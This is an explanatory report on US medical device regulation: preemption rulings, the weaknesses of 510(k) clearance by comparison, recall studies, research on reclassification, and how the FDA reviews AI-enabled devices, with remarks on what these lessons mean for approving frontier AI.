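*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned an approved balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on the label. The Court ruled eight to one that the law barred his claims, including those over the catheter's design and labelling. The FDA had reviewed that specific catheter for safety and effectiveness, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting its safety without permission. A verdict that state law demanded a safer design would therefore add to the federal requirements. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped.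 Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and was unlikely to have taken away their right to sue without saying so.

Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty, for example if it built the device differently from the approved design. They cannot sue merely because the maker deceived the FDA, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that policing such fraud is the agency's job.

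Together, these rulings protect the maker of an approved device from many lawsuits in return for paying for trials and going through a long review. The maker of a cleared device spends less before sale but remains open to those lawsuits. An approval scheme for frontier AI would have to settle whether developers get the same protection, because a weak review that also blocked lawsuits could leave the public worse off than no review.

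The trade is hardest to defend for devices changed by supplement. The Court said in *Riegel* that the FDA assesses supplements by largely the same criteria as original applications, and judges have extended the protection to those devices. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of patients' claims over the Sprint Fidelis wire. No one had tested their version of the wire in a human trial before the FDA approved it, but the approval still barred their claims over its design. Medtronic did agree that year to pay $268 million to settle lawsuits over the wire.

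## Does clearance by comparison keep unsafe devices off the market?

Lora Lohr could sue over her pacemaker because its 510(k) clearance had established so little about its safety, and critics say the same of 510(k) clearance in general. Comparing a new device with an old one keeps dangerous products off the market only if the old one was reasonably safe, and often nobody has checked whether it was.

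### Why equivalence does not prove safety

If a new infusion pump works exactly as well as its predicate, and the predicate did well in proper tests, that is good evidence about the new pump. But if nobody has tested the predicate, both pumps could be dangerous. A longer chain of predicates doesn't help, because each clearance relies only on what was known about the device before it. Many chains go back to a product from before 1976 that the FDA did not assess individually when it set the classes.

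Tests also have margins of error, so a new device can be slightly worse than its predicate without anyone noticing. If reviewers found ten devices in a row equivalent to their predicates, but each performed 2% worse than the one before, the last would perform about 18% worse than the original predicate.

Some chains start with a device that the FDA reviewed on its own merits, either through premarket approval before the agency moved that type down to Class II or through a De Novo request. Special controls can also set a minimum standard, however poor the predicate is. Doctors have used many of the old devices for decades, and the Institute of Medicine accepted this as grounds for some confidence in them. But it found that most predicates were either devices from before 1976 or devices that had themselves been cleared by comparison, and that most Class II types had no special controls.

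### What the Institute of Medicine concluded

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether the 510(k) process protected patients as well as it could. In 2011 the institute answered that the process "lacks the statutory basis to make it a reliable premarket screen". The institute's committee argued that better management cannot turn the process into an evaluation of safety as long as the law requires the FDA to look for equivalence. The FDA described the programme's goals as safe, effective devices and more innovation, but the committee found that Congress had written neither goal into the programme.

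The FDA can ask for clinical studies when a device uses new technology, but it rarely issued a formal refusal in these cases. About 15% of the Class II and III submissions it ruled on in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and it cleared about 99.5% of those. The clearance rate excludes submissions that never got a ruling.

The committee recommended replacing the 510(k) for Class II devices with a system that combines review before sale with monitoring afterwards. It advised the FDA not to spend more on improving the existing process. It did not propose premarket approval for every Class II device, and it thought comparisons with other devices might still form part of the evidence. It said nobody had enough information to design the new system, so it wanted the FDA to collect that information before Congress legislated. Congress has not replaced the 510(k).

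In its report, the committee said it was not suggesting that "all, many, or even any" cleared devices were unsafe, and it saw no public-health crisis. It found the available data too poor for confident conclusions about how safe cleared devices were in use. The committee questioned what a clearance proves and left open how many patients had been harmed.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

An artificial hip has a ball, attached to a stem in the thigh bone, that turns inside a cup fixed in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, both surfaces that rub together are metal. The FDA cleared one such hip, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. In September 2008, Australia's national registry of joint replacements reported that an unusual number of patients needed surgery to replace it. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, giving "declining demand" as a reason. In 2010,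 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the device needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled it worldwide.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510k ancestry of metal on metal hip*, used FDA files to trace the earlier devices (predicates) to which DePuy compared its metal-on-metal hip for clearance, then the predicates of those devices, and so on. They found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 different cups. The clearance had focused on three features, and DePuy had matched each one to different predicates.

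| Feature of the ASR XL | What the predicates were | How they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Porous surface for bone to grow into | Mostly hips that were not metal-on-metal | Substantially different designs |
| Metal ball turning in a metal cup | A small group of metal-on-metal hips, descended from three used before 1976 | Some had different designs or poor results in patients |
| Very large ball, 57 to 63 mm across | In part, devices for replacing only half the joint | Their ball turns against the patient's own cartilage |

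None of the predicates had all three features. The researchers call these "split predicates", using the term more loosely than the FDA does. The chain for the metal joint began with the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash hips. Surgeons had given up all three long before 2008 because patients with them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. Decades of use had therefore shown that the original devices performed poorly, but the 510(k) did not require the FDA to take that evidence into account.

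One metal-on-metal hip then on sale, the original Metasul, did have good clinical evidence. Its cup had a layer of plastic between two layers of metal, and its ball was no more than 32 mm across. Its good results were little evidence of how a solid metal cup with a ball almost twice as wide would perform.

This is predicate drift, which some researchers call "predicate creep". A reviewer could defend each comparison separately, but nobody had tested the combination in patients. Such chains are hard for outsiders to check. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, producing a network of 477 meshes. Some lines of ancestry stopped early because a device's public summary did not name its predicate.

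Laboratory tests did not reveal the problem either. Makers of metal-on-metal hips had given the FDA results from wear tests before clearance. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, manufacturers later examined more than 2,000 removed implants and found more wear than those tests had predicted. Heavy wear was associated with a larger ball and pressure on the rim of the cup, among other factors. The FDA has since helped develop harsher tests.

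A clinical trial might have revealed the problem. In the Australian registry, between nine months and a year after surgery, patients with the ASR XL were already having repeat operations at 2.6 times the rate of patients with conventional hips, after adjustment for age and sex. But a registry follows far more patients than a typical device trial, so a small trial could have missed the difference.

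### High-risk types on the lighter route

One defence of the 510(k) is that Congress never meant it for these hip implants. They were among the older Class III device types that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) until it decided how to regulate them. According to FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, more than 170 Class III types began in this position in the late 1970s. In 1990, Congress told the agency to set a schedule for deciding how to regulate those that remained.

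The FDA was still clearing some types of Class III device through the 510(k) process, by comparison with devices already on the market, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Medical Devices* (2009). *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, gives the GAO report's main figures. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA reviewed 342 Class III submissions through the 510(k) process and cleared 228 of them. Over the same period, it considered 217 original premarket approval applications (PMAs) and approved 78%, or about 169. More Class III devices were therefore cleared by comparison than approved on their own evidence. The GAO concluded that the FDA should either reclassify the device types still going through 510(k) or require PMAs for them.

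The FDA had 26 regulations left to settle in 2009, and 19 device types remained on the 510(k) route in December 2012. Metal-on-metal hips were one of them. FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) records that an expert panel recommended keeping the hips in Class III in August 2001, because too little was known to write special controls. The agency cleared the ASR XL hip seven years later. In January 2013 it proposed requiring PMAs, and it set a deadline of 18 May 2016, almost 40 years after the device law took effect. The FDA now lists no approved metal-on-metal total hip on the US market.

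The hip case thus resulted partly from delay, and the regulator might have prevented it by meeting its deadlines. But delay cannot explain drift among ordinary Class II devices, because they have no later approval stage to wait for.

### Counting recalls

Researchers usually measure how often cleared devices fail by counting recalls. In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) looked up how the devices in 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009, all in the FDA's most serious class, had reached the market. Eighty (71%) had come through the 510(k) process, 21 (19%) through a PMA, and eight (7%) were exempt from review. Thirteen of the 80 cleared devices were in Class III. The researchers concluded that the system needed reform.

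The 71% is a share of recalls, and a route that handles most devices will tend to have most of the recalls even if its devices are safer. Comparing risks requires the recall rate, the proportion of each route's devices that makers later recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) provides the figures for both routes. The study followed every device cleared by 510(k) or approved by an original PMA from 2008 to 2017 until the end of 2019.

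| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices recalled | 3,012 | 84 |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Recall rate | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a most serious recall | 216 | 16 |
| Share of devices with a most serious recall | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Rate of most serious recalls | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Cleared devices accounted for nearly all the recalls, but an approved device was about two and a half times as likely to be recalled as a cleared one. After adjusting for time on the market and medical specialty, the researchers put the ratio at 2.7 for all recalls and 7.3 for the most serious ones.

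These rates do not show that the 510(k) is the better check, because devices that need approval are more dangerous to begin with and the FDA watches them more closely after sale. The devices in the two columns are also counted differently. A significant change to a cleared device adds another 510(k) to the total, but a PMA supplement for a change to an approved device adds nothing. One PMA can therefore cover dozens of versions, and the FDA's database lists any recall resulting from a supplement under the original approval.

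That choice has a large effect. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues counted nearly 6,000 approved devices over nine years, probably because it included supplements, and found that 0.45% had a recall of the most serious kind. By that count, cleared devices looked twice as risky as approved ones. Neither count shows how many cleared devices would have failed if the FDA had reviewed them more fully, which is the question that matters for policy.

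The low absolute recall rates are the better argument for the 510(k). *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* (Maisel, 2011) estimated that 91.5% of clearances were still free of any recall after six years. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 6.2% of 3,194 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, with 0.3% in the most serious class. Many recalls also concern faults that affect few units, sometimes fewer than one in a hundred.

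*An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, a press article reposted by the National Center for Health Research, reports that the FDA defended the pathway by comparing fewer than 150 recalls over five years with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through it. That is about one in 800, but the comparison divides five years of recalls by clearances from a much longer period. In the data from Dubin and colleagues, which follow each device from clearance, about one in 130 had a recall of the most serious type.

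### Do faults pass from one device to the next?

If drift and inherited faults matter, a device's predicates should help predict whether its maker will recall it. Two studies published in JAMA in January 2023 tested this.

Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract the predicates from the public documents for 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had been recalled in one of the two most serious recall classes. Devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). Devices citing more predicates were also more likely to be recalled, although Maisel had warned that submissions with many predicates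 often cover several products, each of which can fail.

About 280 devices, or 0.8% of the sample, had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if makers had recalled all of them, they would have made up only 7% of the recalled devices. Refusing submissions that rely on such predicates would be sensible, but it would not prevent most recalls.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had recalls of the most serious type between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a recall of that type. Devices cleared by comparison with the recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of such a recall as devices cleared by comparison with similar predicates (confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

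That is a strong association, and it fits the idea that devices inherit design faults from their predicates. Matching may not have ruled out every other explanation, since some products are harder to make safe than others. Timing also limits how the FDA could use the finding. According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. In the other cases, a reviewer checking the predicate's record would have found no such recall. To catch those, the agency would have to review the devices descended from a predicate again whenever its maker recalls it.

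### What a fuller review would catch

Maisel also broke down the causes of recalls of cleared devices. Manufacturing processes accounted for 28.8%, faulty materials or components for 16.3% and employee error for 7.1%. Together these three caused just over half of the recalls, and a clinical trial of well-made samples would not have prevented most of those. Design accounted for another 28.4%, and these are the recalls that more evidence before sale is most likely to prevent. Badly controlled changes caused 11.9%.

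Even full approval misses many design faults. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* (Craven, 2026) reports on a JAMA study by Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35% of the devices had a serious recall. The researchers traced 72% of the recalls to causes present before approval, most commonly in the design. The main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months, but the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Few features of a device or its trial predicted a recall.

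Approved devices also drift. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall.

Fuller review would also require many more staff and trials. The Supreme Court's figure of 1,200 hours for a PMA is decades old, but at that rate the 3,966 510(k)s of fiscal year 2025 would take nearly 4.8 million hours. That would require well over 2,000 full-time staff, more than the FDA had for all its device reviews that year. Makers would have to run thousands of extra trials, many of them for changes that a bench test is enough to evaluate. Most critics ask for less than a full review of every device. Redberg, who co-wrote the hip study, called for randomised trials of high-risk devices, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).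 She added that even a PMA does not always include one.

### Harm that nobody counts

All of these studies depend on someone noticing a fault and reporting it. Maisel counted 182,394 reports of harm or malfunction linked to cleared devices from 1996 to 2009, and listed the problems with these reports: many events go unreported, the descriptions are often incomplete, and nobody records how many devices are in use. A hundred reports about a pump could mean that the pump is faulty or that many people use it. A low recall rate could likewise mean that a device has few faults or that few people have looked for them.

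Active monitoring is rare for the devices where it would help most. The American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) summarises a study of heart devices subject to the most serious type of recall, which affected thousands of patients a year. Makers had seldom tested these devices in patients before or after sale, and none of the devices cleared by comparison had been under required surveillance.

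Registries in Australia and Britain exposed the ASR XL's failure rate because they recorded which implant each patient received and whether it later had to be removed. Ardaugh and colleagues wanted the FDA to sponsor a registry too. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that hospitals record each device's unique identification code, so that researchers can connect a failure to a device model and doctors can find the patients who have that model.

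### The FDA's repairs

The FDA has tried to fix the 510(k) without replacing it. In 2019, it opened a performance-based route for certain well-understood device types, such as urinary catheters and bone screws. The maker shows that its device meets FDA performance criteria instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. A mediocre predicate therefore no longer lowers the standard for the new device. But the route is voluntary, it covers only device types with written FDA criteria, and the maker must still name a predicate with the same intended use.

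The agency also tried to discourage reliance on old predicates. In 2018, it said that nearly a fifth of 510(k)s relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and it considered publishing a list of the devices cleared this way. The recall data give this idea little support. Everhart and colleagues found that devices were slightly less likely to be recalled when their newest predicate was older, and Maisel had found the same pattern. Age is therefore a poor warning sign, though this doesn't prove that it makes a predicate safer, since old predicates may be common in fields where designs have settled down.

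In draft guidance from September 2023, the FDA advises makers to choose a predicate that performs at least as well as expected, has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use, and has not been recalled for a design fault. The FDA also asks them to explain their choice in the public summary. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, so a maker can still rely on a weaker predicate.

A firm ban on using recalled devices as predicates would need a change in the law. The head of the FDA's device centre said in 2012 that the agency had to accept any eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered the older device off the market, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's co-authors, called on Congress in 2023 to amend the law. The rule still stands, and because makers carry out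 most recalls without an order, most recalled devices remain available as predicates.

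## What happens when a type of device moves to a stricter or looser class?

One way to test whether approval makes devices safer than clearance does is to follow one type of device before and after the FDA changes its class. If the devices stay much the same, the change in rules may explain a change in how many companies make them or how many patients they harm. Recall rates are poorer evidence, because the riskier devices go through approval.

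### The moved types and their comparisons

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), a working paper, applied this test to 12 device types that the FDA moved on its own initiative from Class III to the looser Class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, digital mammography systems and implants for fusing vertebrae. In an industry survey that Rogers cites, companies put the average cost of FDA requirements at $75 million for a Class III device that needed approval and $24 million for a Class II device that needed clearance.

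Rogers also studied moves from Class II to Class I, which came mainly from two FDA actions in 1996 and 1998. Both actions ended the 510(k) requirement for the affected device types, which included hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Rogers counts both as moves to Class I, although the 1998 action listed the exempted devices as Class II. His results therefore show the effect of dropping review before sale, whatever the device's formal class.

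To estimate what would have happened without the change, he matched each moved type with the two never-reclassified types most like it over the previous five years, for example in patents or reported harm. The moved and matched types had followed similar trends before the moves. He then subtracted the change in the matched types from the change in the moved ones. He repeated this with types that had a similar purpose. For example, he compared daily-wear contact lenses with extended-wear ones, which stayed in Class III. He also repeated it with types that the FDA moved only later.

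The main analysis excludes reclassifications that companies had petitioned for. For those device types, patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large as in the main analysis. Companies may petition when they already have products planned, which would make the effect of the rule change look larger than it was.

### More products and new companies

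The table gives Rogers's estimates using matched types, as yearly averages for one device type.

| | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4* |
| New companies filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | n/a | n/a |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
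| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9* | 0.21 | −0.4* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

After a move from Class III to Class II, patents more than doubled and new devices roughly quadrupled. Other inventors cited the later patents more often. Before the moves, a company that had never submitted a device to the FDA entered a given device type about once every 14 years, and the estimates imply that one entered about every two years afterwards. The least experienced companies increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%.

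Submissions rose immediately, but patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that companies first brought out products they had shelved or were already selling in Europe, while new research took longer.

The gains from dropping 510(k)s were smaller and less certain. The increase in patents almost disappears when Rogers counts only patents classed as medical and excludes drugs. He estimates that prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by about 27% (he reports 32%, but that figure is in log points). The estimated fall is only about 13% when professional medical coders, instead of a language model, link devices to procedures. His insurance data start in 1996, so they include at most two years of prices from before the moves.

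He found no clear change in prices after moves from Class III to Class II, but he could link only three of the 12 device types to a procedure. His earlier ProMarket article, *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), reported that prices fell roughly 35% after such moves, a figure the newer analysis no longer supports.

### What happened to patients

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose from one every four years per type to about three a year. Rogers could not adjust these counts for use because too few of the types were linked to procedures. Patients were probably using many more of the devices after the move, so each device may have been as safe as before, or more dangerous. Rogers writes in his abstract that severe events "do not increase", but his figures cannot establish that.

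Rogers's own rough cost-benefit calculation includes about one extra reported death a year for each type moved to Class II, though the margin of error includes zero. He values that death at $10 million and the new patents at $32 million, so he still finds a net benefit. He counts a fifth of the patents' market value as a gain to society. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a critique of an earlier draft, Fiedler asked whether that was the right share and where the cost of the research was counted.

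Reported harm, by contrast, appeared to fall sharply after device types moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than he would otherwise have expected. The estimated fall of 1.8 reports a year is far larger than the 0.14 a year that these types had before the move, because reports rose for devices generally and rose less for the moved types.

Fiedler traced this to the FDA's database of harm reports, which began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of the moves took effect. If makers of the matched types reported more, the moved types would look safer without any change in the devices. Similar trends before 1996 do little to rule this out, because there were so few reports to compare.

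In the current draft, Rogers replies that serious reports from people other than manufacturers also fell, as did harm per procedure for the 15 device types where he could calculate it. He adds that recalls eventually ran at about half the rate of the matched types, but the two groups began to diverge only about seven years after the moves. After such a long delay, the difference could easily have other causes.

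### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits. He argues that in the early 1990s a 510(k) clearance often protected a company against patients' claims, while a device without clearance had no such protection. Dropping the 510(k) requirement meant a company could expect to pay more if its device hurt someone, so it had a stronger reason to make the device safer.

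The incentive should be weaker for small companies, since they can go bankrupt instead of paying in full. His data fit this. The chance of filing a safety-related patent rose by more than 150% among the larger listed companies and by less among small ones, and reports of serious harm fell less at small companies.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Lohr* complicates this account. It removed much of the protection from lawsuits for cleared devices in general in 1996, the year of the FDA's first action and two years before its second. Many of the comparison types were already exempt from 510(k)s and had no such protection to lose. Greater exposure to lawsuits could still explain the improvement, but the cause might then be the ruling rather than the change of class.

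In 2015 the FDA dropped the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 other Class II types, most of which no longer had much protection from lawsuits. Rogers found no significant change in serious harm, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years. He takes this as support for the liability account, since neither exposure to lawsuits nor safety changed. The result fits Fiedler's objection equally well, because the database had expanded long before 2015, and any false improvement this produced in the 1990s would not have appeared again.

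On either reading, the 2015 result is the most useful safety finding. The FDA stopped reviewing more than 200 types of device before sale, and any resulting harm was too small to detect.

### Which devices the FDA chooses to move

To choose device types for the 1996 action, the FDA scored them on deaths and injuries, weighed against their benefits and how widely people used them. In 1998 it required, among other things, that a type have no reported deaths in previous years and that its makers and the agency understand what made it safe. Moves from Class III could take even longer. Evidence on daily-wear contact lenses built up over a decade in companies' approval applications, much of it confidential, before the FDA announced their reclassification.

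The results therefore apply to devices that already looked safe for their class. Neither group of moved device types includes a life-sustaining device. Fiedler thought the results for moves out of Class III were unlikely to apply to other Class III devices. He also asked why the FDA had treated the matched types differently from those moved from Class II to Class I if the two were so similar.

Rare disasters seldom appear in data like these. Suppose each of the 12 types moved from Class III had 20 years of records, or 240 years in total. A disaster that normally happens with a given type once in a thousand years would probably not occur in that time, even if the looser class had made it twice as likely. This matters more for frontier AI than for contact lenses, because proposals to review AI models are largely about rare, severe harms.

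Rogers studied only moves down. Moves up are so rare that a similar study of stricter classes would have very little to work with.

### The first company pays for the FDA's learning

Even when the rules stay the same, the burden of a class falls as the FDA learns how to assess a type of device. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to enter a new category of devices that needed premarket approval spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later entrants. That implies about 28 months for the first entrant and 21 for the others. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for early movers.

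Stern's analysis covered 847 approvals in 249 product codes from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was. The first device in a category was delayed mainly because the company and the FDA had no established way of reviewing it.

The first company pays for knowledge that its competitors later use. Stern estimated that the delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs* puts this at $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million. Private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the truly new ones. Delay may be part of the reason, but small companies may also lack the money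 for pioneering research.

The study includes only approved devices, so it misses companies that gave up during review or never applied, and the true burden on pioneers may be larger. It also does not show that the extra months were wasted, since careful review of a first device may prevent harm. Stern made the same point in a discussion on the website of IGERT (2013), a US research training programme, where she declined to judge how much safety anyone should trade for speed.

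An agency that began to review frontier AI models would put its first applicants in the same position. It could reduce their burden by publishing a list of expected tests before they apply, or spread the burden by charging later applicants for part of the work.

### Testing stents for longer

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, asked whether gathering more evidence before a device is sold is worth the delay. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. At the time, the European Union let companies sell new stents with less testing than the United States required. They used a survey of hospital catheter labs that recorded how many of each stent a hospital used per month and the price it paid.

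More testing delays good stents and raises the cost of entering the market, but it also helps doctors learn which stents are good. Doctors who are unsure about a new stent may avoid it even when it is better than the old one, so a testing requirement can increase use as well as delay it. In the 2016 revision of their working paper, Grennan and Town concluded that without information from testing, risk would severely reduce the use of stents.

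The researchers modelled these effects to find the amount of testing that would maximise total surplus, which is buyers' benefit minus the price they pay, plus sellers' profits. They could not distinguish US policy from that optimum, but found that the EU would have gained from more testing. In their summary for an LSE blog, they estimated that the best premarket trials would last at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old EU rules required.

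This is evidence for strict review, but it comes from one kind of device. *The FDA and the Regulation of Medical Device Innovation*, a summary of the research, says the stents studied were second- and third-generation, so doctors already had experience with the basic product. The estimated optimum also depends on the model, since nobody observed the US market under EU rules. The data record purchases and prices, so they cannot be used to measure the harm from a defect that doctors had not yet discovered. Grennan and Town advised care in extending the results beyond stents.

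The EU has since tightened its rules, which the two economists called a step in the right direction for stents. There is less evidence on the drawbacks. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts until 2026. In a model published that year, a longer assessment leaves less time to sell under patent protection because patents run from the date of filing. The model estimates that three more years of protection for the EU's highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at that market by about 13%, though no one has yet observed this effect.

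### When is a stricter class worth its cost?

Rogers also tried to estimate how long the FDA should wait before loosening its rules for a type of device. He compared each type's age, counted from its first appearance in a study, patent or FDA submission, with the change in the share of its harm reports that were serious. For moves from Class III to Class II, that share tended to rise for types younger than about 30 years and fall for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the change came at about 63 years. More than 80% of Class III types are already over 30 years old, so he sees many candidates for a lower class.

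Those ages are too uncertain to serve as legal thresholds. The 30-year figure is based on 25 device types, and a language model supplied many of the dates behind the other figure. A regulator also learns little from a device's years in use unless someone records its failures, as the long history of metal-on-metal hips showed.

Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, because the threat of a lawsuit does less to deter a company that cannot pay damages. Insurers would then have a reason to check safety and charge more for risky products. He argues that regulators could loosen their rules earlier where this insurance is credible, but should wait longer where it isn't.

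Longer trials were worthwhile for stents because doctors could not otherwise tell how well a new one would work. Patients could already sue the makers of more than 200 other types of device, and dropping review of those devices did no detectable harm. How strict regulation should be depends on how much people already know about the product and whether its maker will have to pay if it fails.

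## How have the classes coped with medical devices that use AI?

The FDA already applies its three classes to AI, because software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can count as a medical device. Most of these products do one narrow job, such as marking possible tumours on a scan. The agency reviews them through its existing routes and has added a way to approve planned updates in advance. Products built on large language models fit these routes less well because they can respond to almost any question, and the FDA is still working out how to review them.

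### Which routes AI devices take

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026 for its guide *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), with 76% of them in radiology. By its count, 1,553 of all entries (96.2%) came through the 510(k), 40 through De Novo requests and 21 through premarket approval.

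The 96% share is close to the 510(k) share for devices of all kinds, which is about 98% in recent counts of clearances, De Novo grants and original approvals. The agency therefore does not seem to have opened a lighter route for AI. Kim (2026), in the law review article *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, nonetheless calls the 96% share a clear sign that the device rules are failing. Authorisations of AI devices rose fast, from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, while total device authorisations stayed roughly level.

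Kim's main objection is to comparing a machine-learning model with a conventional program. The program follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but the model relies on statistical patterns it extracted from data. Kim doubts that one can be substantially equivalent to the other, and suggests that the FDA regulate medical AI as a drug or set up a new centre for it.

The 510(k) does allow different technology, as long as it raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Suppose an older program marks suspicious spots on a mammogram using handwritten rules, and a new one uses a neural network. A reviewer could ask how many tumours each program misses, which applies to both. But the question of whether the program works on patients unlike those in its training data may seem specific to the new one. Whether the new program meets the condition therefore depends on how broadly the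 reviewer words the question, as with the knee implant's coating.

### Predicates, trials and recalls

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023, *The Lancet Digital Health*) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next in the chain of predicates, which the researchers considered a safety concern. A program that measures an organ and one that looks for disease in it can fail in different ways, so a good record for the first is weak evidence that the second is safe.

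Little of the published evidence concerns patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows what happens to them. Twelve had posted results, and three had been studied for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

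Makers also send the FDA accuracy tests that they never publish, so these figures do not mean that they tested only three devices. A test on stored scans can show how often a program finds a known tumour, but not whether doctors make better decisions with its help. A doctor might ignore the program's warnings, or trust it so much that she stops looking for what it misses.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, or 6.3%, had been recalled. These devices had 182 recalls between them, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The 6.3% rate is lower than the 10.7% that Dubin and colleagues found for cleared devices in general, but many of the AI devices were new and had less time to fail. A recall can also have nothing to do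 with a device's AI, since the FDA's list of AI devices includes whole scanners. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

A wrong answer from software is also easy to overlook. A broken hip implant sends the patient back to hospital, whereas a tumour that a program failed to mark may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The low recall rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than it would be for an implant.

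### How makers agree updates in advance

A maker can improve a machine-learning model by retraining it on new data, perhaps several times a year. Under the ordinary rules, each update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k), and a decision takes 141 days on average.

With a predetermined change control plan, a device's maker asks the FDA to accept a set of future changes when the agency first reviews the device. The FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, before Congress explicitly authorized it to do so, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). IntuitionLabs dates the FDA's final guidance on plans for AI software to 18 August 2025.

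The maker has to supply three things:

- a description of each change it intends to make
- a protocol that sets out the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol and keeps records. If the plan does not describe a change, or an update fails the plan's tests, the maker must follow the ordinary rules and may need a new 510(k). The maker cannot use a plan to give a device a new intended use.

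A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The maker tests it on 1,000 scans never used for training, 200 with bleeding and 800 without. The program finds 184 of the 200 bleeds and raises 80 false alarms. In its plan, the maker proposes to retrain the program on scans from more hospitals and release a new version only if it finds at least 184 of the bleeds with no more than 80 false alarms. A real plan would also set statistical margins and check results for different groups of patients and types of scanner.

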